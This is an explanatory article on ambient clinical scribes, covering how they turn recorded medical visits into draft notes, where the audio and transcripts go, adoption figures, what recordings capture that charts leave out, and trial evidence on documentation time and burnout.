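# Ambient clinical scribes and what AI systems learn by listening to medical visits

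## What is an ambient clinical scribe, and how does it work?

An ambient clinical scribe is software that records the conversation between a patient and a clinician and drafts the medical note from it. The note covers what the patient reported, what the examination showed, the clinician's assessment and the next steps. It goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds the patient's chart. US doctors spend roughly 2.3 hours on notes and other paperwork for every eight hours of patient care, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Hospitals buy scribes mainly to reduce that time.

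The word "ambient" distinguishes these products from dictation software. A clinician who dictates composes the note mentally and speaks it into a microphone, and the software types it out. With an ambient scribe, the clinician talks to the patient, and the software writes a note from what the people in the room say. These products are also called "AI scribes", "ambient AI", "ambient documentation" and, in Britain, "ambient voice technology".

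### One visit, step by step

At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, 46 clinicians from 17 specialties tried DAX Copilot, a scribe from Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, for five weeks (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025, *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*). At each visit, the clinician asked the patient, and anyone else present, to agree to an audio recording. The clinician then pressed a record button on the page for that visit in the EHR's phone app, carried on with the appointment hands-free, and pressed stop at the end. A draft of the whole note or only a section, such as the history of the present illness, was usually ready in less than a minute.

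Several pieces of software run in sequence to produce that draft. Kuhn (2026) describes the sequence for other clinicians in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*.

An ambient clinical scribe uses the microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop, which picks up every sound in range, including the clinician, the patient, a spouse and noise from the corridor. The device measures the strength of the signal thousands of times a second and stores each measurement as a number. Some products save these numbers as a recording and process them afterwards, while others process them during the visit. Either way, the later steps use only this audio. If the clinician notices a rash and doesn't mention it, or the patient points to the place that hurts without naming it, that information isn't in the data. Clinicians who use scribes therefore have reason to say their examination findings out loud,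 which one physician in the Pennsylvania pilot found awkward.

Automatic speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. A stretch of sound may fit more than one sequence of words, particularly when people interrupt each other, speak quickly or use medical terms. The software uses probability to produce a sequence that fits both the sound and the patterns in its training data.

A medical transcript is not much use unless it shows who said what, so the software also has to identify the speakers. This step is called diarization or, more plainly, speaker attribution. The software separates speech from silence and background noise, groups the stretches that seem to come from one voice, and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. Mistakes in this step can make the record wrong even when every word is transcribed correctly. For example, a doctor's question, "Any chest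 pain?", can be recorded as the patient's symptom, and a remark about a mother's diabetes can end up in the patient's own history.

The labelled transcript then goes to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model's software splits the transcript into small pieces of text and converts them to numbers. The model then computes a likely next piece of text, adds it, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. It also uses instructions about the note's format and, in some products, the clinician's style preferences. The resulting draft leaves out most of the conversation and condenses the rest into medical-record language under the usual headings. Kuhn objects to calling this draft a summary of the visit. The objection is fair, because the wording depends on the template and on statistical patterns in a great deal of other text as well as on the transcript.

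Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake can carry through to the draft. In the last step, the clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, and from then on is responsible for what it contains. Some products also let the clinician check the draft against the transcript. Microsoft's training *Exercise* on ambient recording has users practise switching between the two.

### "Always listening"

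With most ambient scribes, a clinician has to switch the scribe on for each visit. Microsoft's *Record a patient conversation*, the instructions for its current scribe, Dragon Copilot, tells the clinician to select an icon, which turns blue as a timer starts, and to select it again when the visit is over. Patients can also ask for a pause, Eric Boose, a family physician at Cleveland Clinic, says in KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*. If the patient refuses to be recorded, Microsoft suggests that the clinician record a spoken recap after the visit, so the recording holds only the clinician's account.

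Once recording starts, an ambient scribe captures everything said until it stops, including small talk, questions about relatives and asides to a nurse alongside the symptoms. The language model sorts this material only later, when it drafts the note, so the system also takes in everything the note leaves out.

### What a session leaves behind, and who handles it

A scribe session can leave four things: the audio, the transcript, the draft note and the signed note. They pass through different hands.

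The clinician's device records the audio, and some or all of the data then goes to the vendor, the company that supplies the scribe. The vendor's systems produce the transcript, and vendors typically delete both the audio and the transcript within weeks or months. Access to the transcript can also be limited within the hospital. According to Nuance's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)*, only the nurse who made the recording can open the transcript in the nursing version of Dragon Copilot, and the nurse's manager cannot.

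The vendor sends the draft note back to the clinician. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of scribes, notes that the draft appears in the EHR if the scribe is connected to it, while clinicians using a standalone product have to transfer the text by hand. The signed note stays with the health system as part of the patient's record. Patients have a right to see it, but they typically have no access to the audio or the transcript, Majid Afshar, a physician at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the New York Times.

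A session mainly produces these four things, but it can produce others. Microsoft says its product also holds "user-specific adaptation data", meaning voice patterns and details of the surroundings that help the software transcribe a particular user more accurately. Kuhn adds metadata and other by-products of processing, which can remain outside the clinical record after the visit.

The vendor rarely does all of this alone. It may rent computers from a cloud company or use another firm's AI models, and these suppliers are its subprocessors. When Epic, the largest EHR vendor in the US, announced its own scribe, a spokesperson told Digital Health News that Epic would listen through its phone and tablet apps, Microsoft would supply the transcription, speaker separation and "important note components", and Epic would assemble the final note (*Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool*,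 2025). A hospital that buys a scribe from its EHR vendor may still be sending its patients' conversations through a second company.

In the US, a contract called a business associate agreement legally binds these parties. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires one between a health provider and any vendor that handles patient data on the provider's behalf, and under it the vendor must protect the data. Paul Lukac, chief AI officer at UCLA Health, told the New York Times that if a doctor picks a scribe outside the hospital's approved system and there is no formal contract, the vendor is bound only by its own terms of service and not by HIPAA.

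### From dictation to language models

Doctors handed off note-writing long before AI. They dictated to human transcribers and later to speech-recognition software, and some worked with a medical scribe, a person who documents the visit while the doctor attends to the patient. Researchers then began to write about a "digital scribe". The paper *AI Scribes in Health Care* recounts how Coiera and colleagues imagined progress in three stages, starting with systems that a human leads with help from tools such as dictation. The early software used speech recognition and older statistical methods. Authors have routinely put "AI" in the name only in recent years.

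For a while, people and language models shared the work. *Large Language Models in Surgery*, a review, cites a study of a hybrid service that combined virtual scribes with generative AI, which produces new text. Products that draft the note without a human scribe then spread quickly. By March 2025 health systems were implementing about 60 different scribes, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). The institute could recall no other technology that had spread so fast without a regulatory mandate. Some enthusiasm was to be expected, since the institute drew on a taskforce that included Microsoft, Abridge, Nabla and Suki, which all sell scribes, but later survey data also show rapid adoption.

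Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* described Microsoft and Abridge, a US start-up, as the market leaders at the start of 2026. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge and a product called ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of installations in US hospitals that used Epic's records in June 2025. Abridge has kept growing. In August 2026 it was expanding its clinical intelligence agent across more than 300 health systems (Pennic, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*, 2026), and in September it won a place on a contract to supply ambient AI to the US Veterans Health Administration (Pennic, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, 2026).

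Epic released its own scribe, AI Charting, in February 2026. That changed the market because Epic already held more than 42% of the US acute care hospital market in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. A hospital can now get a scribe from the company that runs its charts, and the product can suggest orders as well as write notes. Oracle Health, another EHR vendor, has built similar features. The research firm KLAS collects ratings from health care organisations. Its October 2026 report, *Ambient AI 2026* (Bird and Blauer, 2026), found that these built-in tools were putting pressure on independent vendors over price and integration. It found Heidi Health and Nabla hit hardest and Abridge ahead in buying decisions. It also recorded a sharp fall in Microsoft's ratings and found that the EHR vendors' own scribes still trailed the rest of the market on performance.

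### How many clinicians use them

According to press reports in 2026, about 30% of US doctors used ambient clinical scribes. The New York Times article gave that figure without naming a survey, but two surveys had similar results.

In polls by Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals, 20% of physician members said in spring 2025 that they used voice-based documentation tools such as ambient listening or AI scribes, and 29% said so between November 2025 and January 2026. Doximity warns that its respondents may not represent all physicians. The American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 30% of physicians used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. The latter share was 13% in 2023 and 21%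 in 2024, according to the AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*.

Doximity's 29% is the more likely source of the press figure because its question mentioned scribes by name, while the AMA's categories include work a doctor can do with an ordinary chatbot and no recording. But this is a guess, and even Doximity's wording could also cover plain dictation. Roughly three in ten is a fair estimate for the start of 2026, and the share is probably higher now because it was rising fast.

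The figures for hospitals look much larger. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 73% used ambient documentation. The study of Epic's customers put the share at 62.6% for June 2025, counting every hospital in a health system that had installed a scribe or was still installing one. Both results are consistent with the 30% figure for doctors, because a hospital can count as a user when only some of its clinicians have the tool, and a trial as small as Pennsylvania's might be enough. KFF Health News reports that nearly a third of physician practices have scribes, but this isn't directly comparable with the other figures, since a practice may be one doctor or several hundred.

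Clinicians who have a scribe vary in how much they use it. The Peterson institute found that health systems tended to have some who used it heavily, some who used it for certain visits, and some who rarely used it or had stopped. As an example of heavy use, *Beyond human ears* cites one large system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million encounters in 14 months.

Estimates of how many British general practitioners (GPs) use a scribe depend on whom researchers ask and when. *Ambient AI in primary care* reported that 14% of the 1,003 GPs who answered a survey through the website Doctors.net.uk in August 2025 were using one, and most of those used Heidi Health's. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 40% of 598 GPs. Growth in use surely explains some of the gap, but doctors who use scribes may also be more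 likely to answer a survey about them. In the later study, another 23% of GPs had stopped using a scribe, and current users recorded between 5% and 100% of their consultations.

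## What does a scribe capture that a written chart leaves out?

Clinicians who write their own notes filter the visit as they go. For example, a doctor might hear that a patient's daughter is getting married, decide that it has no bearing on the patient's sore knee, and leave it out of the note. An ambient scribe captures the conversation first and filters it later.

An ambient scribe processes the small talk in a visit even when it leaves it out of the note. Kristine Lee, a primary care physician at The Permanente Medical Group, has known some of her patients for decades. In AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, she described how the scribe left out the talk of children and pets and the Christmas greetings, and produced the note she would otherwise have typed.

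### A fifteen-minute visit

The following visit is invented, as an illustration. A 61-year-old woman sees her family doctor for 15 minutes about her blood pressure, and her husband comes too. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so the transcript runs to some 2,250 words. The signed note has 250, about a ninth of that. It gives her readings, a new dose, her poor sleep and a follow-up date. The recording holds a good deal more:

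- The patient gossips about a neighbour's divorce, and a nurse looks in to ask about another patient by name.
- The patient asks the doctor to keep something off the record: the sleeping tablets she has been taking are her sister's. The doctor writes only that she has tried a sleeping tablet.
- She says that her son is drinking again, and her husband mentions his own chest pains.
- The doctor wonders aloud whether an overactive thyroid explains the poor sleep, asks a few questions and drops the idea.
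- The doctor quotes the wrong dose, corrects it a minute later, and is short with the husband when he interrupts.
- Everyone's voice is there, with its pitch, pace, pauses and accent.

The transcript keeps nearly all of this. Only the audio keeps the sharpness in the doctor's tone and the sound of the voices.

A 250-word note is realistic in some settings. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 patients. The median AI draft had 168 words, and the median final note had 203.

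A scribe changes the doctor's position most when a patient asks to go off the record. A doctor who types can agree by not typing, but a running scribe has already captured the remark, so the doctor can only delete the recording afterwards or keep the remark out of the note. The recording is also a different kind of evidence. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, discuss a hypothetical patient who wants to ask a new doctor about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms but doesn't want audio evidence of having used them. A recording would have the patient admitting the use in a recognisable voice, where a chart would have only the doctor's paraphrase, such as "occasional cannabis use".

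### What charts already missed

Written charts leave out important information as well as small talk. *Lost in transcription* (2025) compared video of 135 patient encounters on surgical ward rounds with the notes clinicians wrote without AI. Of 1,230 major discussion points, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly, left out 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. On one round, someone reported 20 mL of fluid from a patient's abdominal drain, but the note gave 280 mL.

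Clinic notes were little better in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), which compared the notes from 49 visits to 11 clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with recordings of those visits. Only 25 notes gave a reason for the visit, and 31 matched the transcript on the problems that patients raised themselves. So a recording also holds clinical facts that a busy clinician forgot or had no time to write down, which is the best argument for capturing everything first.

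### What family doctors found in their notes

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area between September and November 2024. Two researchers shadowed five of them for up to four hours each and watched visits where the patient agreed. The other 12 talked the researchers through how they used their scribes, on screen and with a test patient's record where possible. Interviews with all 17 supplied most of the findings. The doctors had used six products between them, including Heidi and Tali AI.

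Ten of the 17 said that notes contained things that didn't belong there. One man told his doctor that his wife's leg hurt as well, and the scribe included this in his note. Another patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe's draft listed it as the main diagnosis. The language model therefore fails to filter out some of what a doctor would have ignored, and these details reach the chart unless the doctor spots and removes them.

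Fourteen of the 17 doctors also described things the scribes missed. Besides gestures, the notes lacked what doctor and patient both knew and had no need to repeat. One doctor talked with a woman with metastatic cancer about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. The cancer was the reason for the whole conversation, but it was missing from the draft. The notes also lacked thoughts that doctors held back because they might frighten a patient. One doctor told a woman that a lump needed more tests, and only later wrote that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning.

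A recording and a chart each hold things that the other lacks. In the emergency department trial, doctors added a median of 50 words to each AI draft and typically deleted none. Doctors also make some additions through the scribe itself. After a patient had left, one Toronto doctor typed an instruction telling the scribe to add that the patient had "very significant health anxiety", which the doctor had never said in the room.

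Huang and colleagues also discuss people who come up in conversation. The son who drinks and the neighbour with the divorce are invented, but real patients mention people like them, and a patient who agrees to a recording can't agree on their behalf. Charts have always held some facts about relatives, such as a father's heart attack, but the clinician chose those facts for their medical relevance and usually wrote down only the relationship and the disease. A transcript can include the relative's name, job and quarrels. Huang and colleagues want scribes to flag such references for the doctor before they enter the record, and want developers to consider how to handle them in the transcript too.

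The study has clear limits. It counts how many doctors described a problem and doesn't give an error rate. Fourteen of the 17 doctors were satisfied with their scribes, 12 had used one for less than six months, and the researchers interviewed no patients. The products studied are also two years old. Huang and colleagues expect mistakes about who was speaking to become less of a problem as the software improves, but they expect the limits of audio to remain.

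### How scribes change the notes themselves

If scribes take in more of a visit, some of the extra may end up in the chart. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison that covers psychiatric symptoms. It used 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two academic health systems in eastern Massachusetts. A quarter came from visits with an ambient scribe. The researchers matched these by age, sex, race and history of depression with three other sets: visits with a remote human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits without a scribe the year before. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then scored the symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas, including "negative valence", which covers feelings such as fear and loss, and "social", which covers how the person relates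 to others.

| Notes from visits with | Mean length (characters) | Negative valence score | Social score | Visits with a depression diagnosis, antidepressant or mental health referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | 13,629 | 2.05 | 1.70 | 14% |
| Human scribe | 16,252 | 1.79 | 1.46 | 17% |
| No scribe, same period | 7,932 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 17% |
| No scribe, year before | 7,489 | 1.55 | 1.26 | 16% |

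Notes from an ambient scribe were about 72% longer than unscribed notes from the same period and scored higher in all six areas. Patients in the four groups had nearly identical average scores on a standard depression questionnaire, so the difference probably comes from what the notes recorded rather than how ill the patients were. Length can't fully explain the higher scores, because human scribes wrote the longest notes and those scored lower. However, a language model scored text that another language model had drafted, so the scores may partly reflect phrasing. The social score also provides little information about circumstances such as housing, debt or safety at home.

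More documentation didn't lead to more treatment. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a psychiatric intervention were 17% lower with an ambient scribe than with no scribe. Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, much as pilots lose proficiency with autopilot. But antidepressant prescriptions and referrals barely differed between visits with an ambient scribe and unscribed visits in the same period. Most of the gap came from the diagnosis codes, which clinicians entered for depression at 9% of visits with an ambient scribe and 12% of unscribed visits. The researchers also had no data on individual clinicians, so the doctors who took up the scribe may have differed from the others.

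In emergency departments, by contrast, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found that notes were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjusting for the patient's condition and other factors. Shorter notes could contain less padding or could be missing content, as the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) points out. The setting probably matters, because emergency notes written without a scribe already averaged 11,087 characters, well above the average for unscribed check-up notes in Massachusetts.

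Studies that compare a scribe's note with a clinician's note from the same appointment avoid the problem of unlike patients, but they are small. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), reviewers of 18 such pairs rated the scribe's notes 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness and the clinicians' notes 3.94. Clinicians in the University of Pennsylvania pilot also told Duggan and colleagues that the scribe's notes helped them recall visits in more detail than they would have captured themselves. Physicians whom Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* complained about long notes, though some thought the length preserved things that would have gone unwritten. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) lists the effect on the patient's own story among those that evaluations have mostly failed to measure.

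### What a voice gives away

A recording also captures how people speak, which some illnesses change. Researchers have tried to detect those changes with software that turns audio into numbers. Some of the numbers are measurements a person could understand, such as pitch, loudness and the length of pauses, and others are long lists of values from inside a speech-recognition model. A classifier then learns which patterns go with an illness, using recordings of people whose condition the researchers have already assessed.

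In *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied speech under conditions close to those in which a scribe works. They recorded routine visits by 787 New York patients aged 55 or over, none with a known diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The patients then took a standard test of memory, attention and language, and 21% scored in the impaired range for their age and education.

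The best model used only the sound of the conversation, not the words. Its AUC was 0.733, which means that if you pick one impaired and one unimpaired patient at random, the model gives the impaired one the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Performance was similar on 179 patients in Chicago, with an AUC of 0.727.

The model is a weak screening test. In Chicago it flagged 68% of the impaired patients, but also 36% of the others. Only about 30% of the patients it flagged were impaired, compared with the one in five older patients who Colonel and colleagues assume have undiagnosed impairment. They call this high accuracy, which overstates it. A flag might justify offering someone a proper test, but it would be a poor basis for a conclusion about that person.

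The recordings in this study date from August 2020 to December 2021, but the best model relied on Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. Later tools can therefore extract more from saved audio than was possible on the day of the visit.

Another dementia model, *SpeechDETECT* (2026), had an AUC of 0.80 on the benchmark its developers trained it on and 0.70 on a more varied set of recordings. Such drops are common when recordings come from a new setting.

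There is more evidence on depression, but it comes from settings less like an ordinary medical visit. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression. Depressed people tended to speak more slowly and quietly, with longer pauses and a flatter pitch. Some studies reported accuracy above 90%, but 54 of the 68 used set tasks such as reading a passage aloud, and only two tested their findings on an independent sample. In one study, the models could track depression over time in patients they already had data on, but did little better than chance on new patients. None of the 68 studies examined ambient monitoring during routine care.

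Pitch alone is a poor guide to depression. Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026) pooled six studies in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* and found that depressed people's voices were 1.82 Hz lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) describes voice analysis for mental illness as "not yet ready for use in practice".

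Deleting the audio wouldn't remove every clue of this kind, because word choice in a transcript carries information too. In one study in Uy and colleagues' review, a model that used language did better than one that used sound alone.

At least one scribe vendor already passes visits on for voice analysis. *Transforming Clinical Workflows with Microsoft Dragon Copilot’s Partner-Driven AI Innovations* (dineshsamtani, 2025), a post on Microsoft's healthcare blog, describes how Dragon Copilot can send patient audio to Canary Speech, a Utah company that screens voices for mental health and neurological disorders. Canary's software returns a summary of the patient's cognitive and behavioural state to the clinician in Dragon Copilot, ideally during the visit. Microsoft and Canary were still validating the product in October 2025. By March 2026, Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale* (2026) listed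 Canary among the partners whose apps hospitals could buy through its marketplace. The announcement reported more than 100,000 clinicians using Dragon Copilot but gave no figure for Canary's app. Canary Speech acknowledges in *What to Look For in Ambient Voice Biomarker Technology* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared any such software for diagnosis.

### What the recording holds about the clinician

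A patient may appear in a few recordings a year, while a doctor who uses a scribe all day appears in dozens a week. Over time, the recordings can therefore contain more information about the doctor than about any one patient.

Before scribes, the clinician usually wrote the only lasting account of the visit, including their own conduct. A typed note doesn't show that the doctor interrupted, forgot to ask about allergies or gave the wrong dose before correcting it. The ward-round researchers needed film to show that notes were wrong. Scribes make that kind of check possible for ordinary visits, and hospitals or lawyers could use the transcripts to audit clinicians.

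Doctors who use scribes also say more aloud. Some in the Toronto study narrated their examinations and summed up at the end of the visit so that the software would catch everything. One said using a scribe had encouraged them to explain the reasoning behind their advice. Ten of the 17 thought scribes helped patients understand their care. Talking more also puts much more of the doctor's thinking on the recording, including ideas that turn out to be wrong.

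Companies have begun to analyse how clinicians talk. In February 2025 Press Ganey, which surveys patients for health systems, announced that it would use Microsoft's DAX Copilot to analyse the content and tone of visits alongside its survey results. It said it wanted to address patients' concerns early and help clinicians communicate with more empathy. Fierce Healthcare's *Press Ganey partners with Microsoft in generative AI expansion* noted that, unlike ordinary scribing, this produces an analysis of the conversation's "tone and sentiment" rather than a clinical note. A hospital that combines this analysis with survey scores could learn which of its doctors sound impatient, information a chart would not contain.

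Software can also learn about a patient from the way the clinician speaks. Early results in *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* (2026) suggest that adding the nurse's speech and the timing of turns in recorded home visits improved the detection of cognitive impairment in patients. Uy and colleagues describe a study of telephone interviews with people who had bipolar disorder, in which the clinicians' way of speaking changed with the patient's mood.

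Detecting a clinician's own state from the voice is far less developed. Uy and colleagues found no study of burnout, and only one that mainly recruited health workers. It used short phone recordings to model the stress that 89 French professionals reported during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ambient recordings could supply the long-term data this research lacks, since they can capture the same clinician's voice over months. Uy and colleagues see that potential, but they want any such study to have explicit rules for using the audio for anything other than writing the patient's note.

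## What do clinicians and hospitals gain from scribes?

Hospitals let software record whole conversations because they expect it to save clinicians time and make the job less exhausting. The best studies suggest it does both. Clinicians with a scribe save only minutes a day, but their burnout scores improve more than you would expect from so small a saving.

Most of these studies take their timings from the EHR, which logs how long a clinician spends writing notes, reading charts and answering messages. Burnout scores come from questionnaires.

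### The UCLA trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first randomized trials of scribes. The researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to three groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got Nabla, and the third kept writing notes as usual. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and covered about 72,000 visits.

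The Nabla group's average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But the control group, which had no scribe, also got faster by 18 seconds, so Nabla's advantage was about 23 seconds a note. Without a control group, the saving would have looked nearly twice as large. The trial's statistical analysis estimated Nabla's advantage at 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX's advantage was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

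Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. The averages include visits without a scribe, so Nabla probably saved more than 23 seconds when it was running. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also compared the products directly and found Nabla 7.8% faster, but the interval ran from 0.1% to 15.5%, which is weak evidence for choosing one vendor over the other.

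Both products improved the burnout measures by similar amounts. On the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, DAX users gained 2.83 points over the control group and Nabla users gained 2.69. Task load and work exhaustion scores also improved in both groups, although the Nabla improvements narrowly missed statistical significance. These were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them.

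Physicians reported one mild patient safety event. On average, they said they saw clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. These are physicians' impressions, and an audit of the notes might produce different results.

### The Wisconsin trial

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin trial of the Abridge scribe with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The trial used a stepped design, which randomly assigned all the clinicians to three waves of 21 to 23 that started using the scribe at different points over 24 weeks. The researchers could therefore compare clinicians with their own earlier scores and with colleagues who were still waiting.

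One of the trial's two main outcomes was a five-point score combining work exhaustion with interpersonal disengagement, a sense of detachment from other people. The score fell by 0.44 points, and the share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

The other main outcome, professional fulfilment, rose by 0.14 points, which the researchers did not count as significant. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.28, which just excludes zero and would normally be significant. But the researchers had split the usual 5% allowance for a false positive between their two main outcomes, so each had to meet a stricter standard.

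Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (0.36 hours). Work outside normal hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but much of that drop came from a few extreme values produced when the researchers converted the logs to a standard eight-hour day. Without the top 3% of observations, the reduction was about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and no longer significant. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that documentation fell by 30 minutes a day. That looks more like the unstable after-hours result than the result for notes, so 22 minutes is the safer figure.

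The researchers also had a language model score 7,966 notes for quality. The averages out of 5 were 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for how well the note pulled information together. Afshar and Baumann's slides don't compare these with scores for notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so they don't show whether the scribe made notes better or worse.

The hospital also spent $4.4 million less on virtual scribes, as the number of its clinicians using them fell from 250 to 35. A hospital that had never paid for human scribes couldn't make this saving.

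### Five academic centres

Both trials took place in a single health system. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) is a much larger study, covering 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres. Of these, 1,809 got access to DAX Copilot, Abridge or Ambience between June 2023 and August 2025. The study was not randomized, and clinicians at four of the five centres opted in to using a scribe.

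The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among clinicians who didn't get a scribe from the change among those who did. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, the adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 hours to 2.57 after they got a scribe, while the other clinicians' rose from 2.55 hours to 2.66 over the same period. The two changes differ by about 13 minutes. After adjusting for the number of visits, the month and fixed differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated a reduction of 16 minutes, or about 10% of documentation time.

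Total time in the EHR fell by only 13.4 minutes, or 3%. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the time they saved on other EHR work, such as patient messages and test results. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

The minutes saved are per eight hours of scheduled patient time, so a doctor with two full clinic days a week would save about half an hour a week. Secondary reports have confused this unit. Mass General Brigham, in *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, calls the reductions "daily", which is right only for someone who sees patients for eight hours that day. Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time*, reports 16 minutes per encounter. That can't be right, because ten visits would then save about as much time as these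 clinicians spent on all their documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time.

The study also found 0.49 extra visits a week, which The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* misreported as half a visit per day. The visits were extra only relative to colleagues who didn't adopt scribes. Both groups saw fewer patients as the study went on, but adopters' visits fell less, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated the added revenue at about $167 a month per clinician, but did not compare this with the price of the scribe.

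Clinicians' results vary widely around the averages. In the table below, minutes are per eight hours of scheduled patient time, and an asterisk marks a result that chance could explain.

| Clinicians who got a scribe | Number | Documentation time | Work outside scheduled hours | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,809 | −16.0 min | −3.1 min* | +0.49 |
| Used it for at least half of visits | 577 | −27.3 min | −5.5 min* | +1.02 |
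| Used it less, or use unknown | 1,232 | −9.8 min | −1.9 min* | +0.20* |
| Primary care | 509 | −26.9 min | −3.4 min* | +0.18* |
| Women | 1,047 | −19.9 min | −6.2 min | +0.48 |
| Men | 762 | −10.8 min | +0.8 min* | +0.51 |

Rotenstein, quoted by Mass General Brigham, concludes that hospitals should help clinicians become comfortable enough with scribes to use them often. That may help some of them. But clinicians decide how often to use a scribe, and those it suits will use it most, so persuading a reluctant surgeon to record every visit might not save 27 minutes.

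These differences may also help explain why the Wisconsin trial found a larger saving than the UCLA trial. In Wisconsin, 79% of the clinicians were women, and clinicians with access typically used the scribe for about 71% of their notes.

### Why pilots report larger savings

Hospitals usually pilot a scribe before buying it widely, and pilots often report much bigger gains. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours charting there also fell by up to 16.6%. Both figures are the best results, not typical ones. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%, but in simulated visits.

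Many pilots enrol volunteers, who may be the people with the most to gain. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a service in Massachusetts that combined AI drafts with a human virtual scribe. Of 181 eligible primary care clinicians, 66 signed up, and they had more patients on their lists than those who didn't. Their after-hours work rose by 32.1% by day 10, then dropped to 41.7% below its starting level by day 50, so a ten-day pilot would have shown only the increase.

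*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) found that physicians who had spent the longest on notes saved the most time. They may have had more time to save. Some may also have been measured when they were unusually slow at writing notes and would have sped up anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A control group helps to separate these two explanations.

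Even a comparison group can mislead if its members are too different. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot in which nurse practitioners and other advanced practice providers spent an average of 6 minutes writing each note, while colleagues outside the pilot spent 14. But those colleagues' individual averages ranged from 1 to 72 minutes, so some of the eight-minute gap could have existed before anyone had a scribe.

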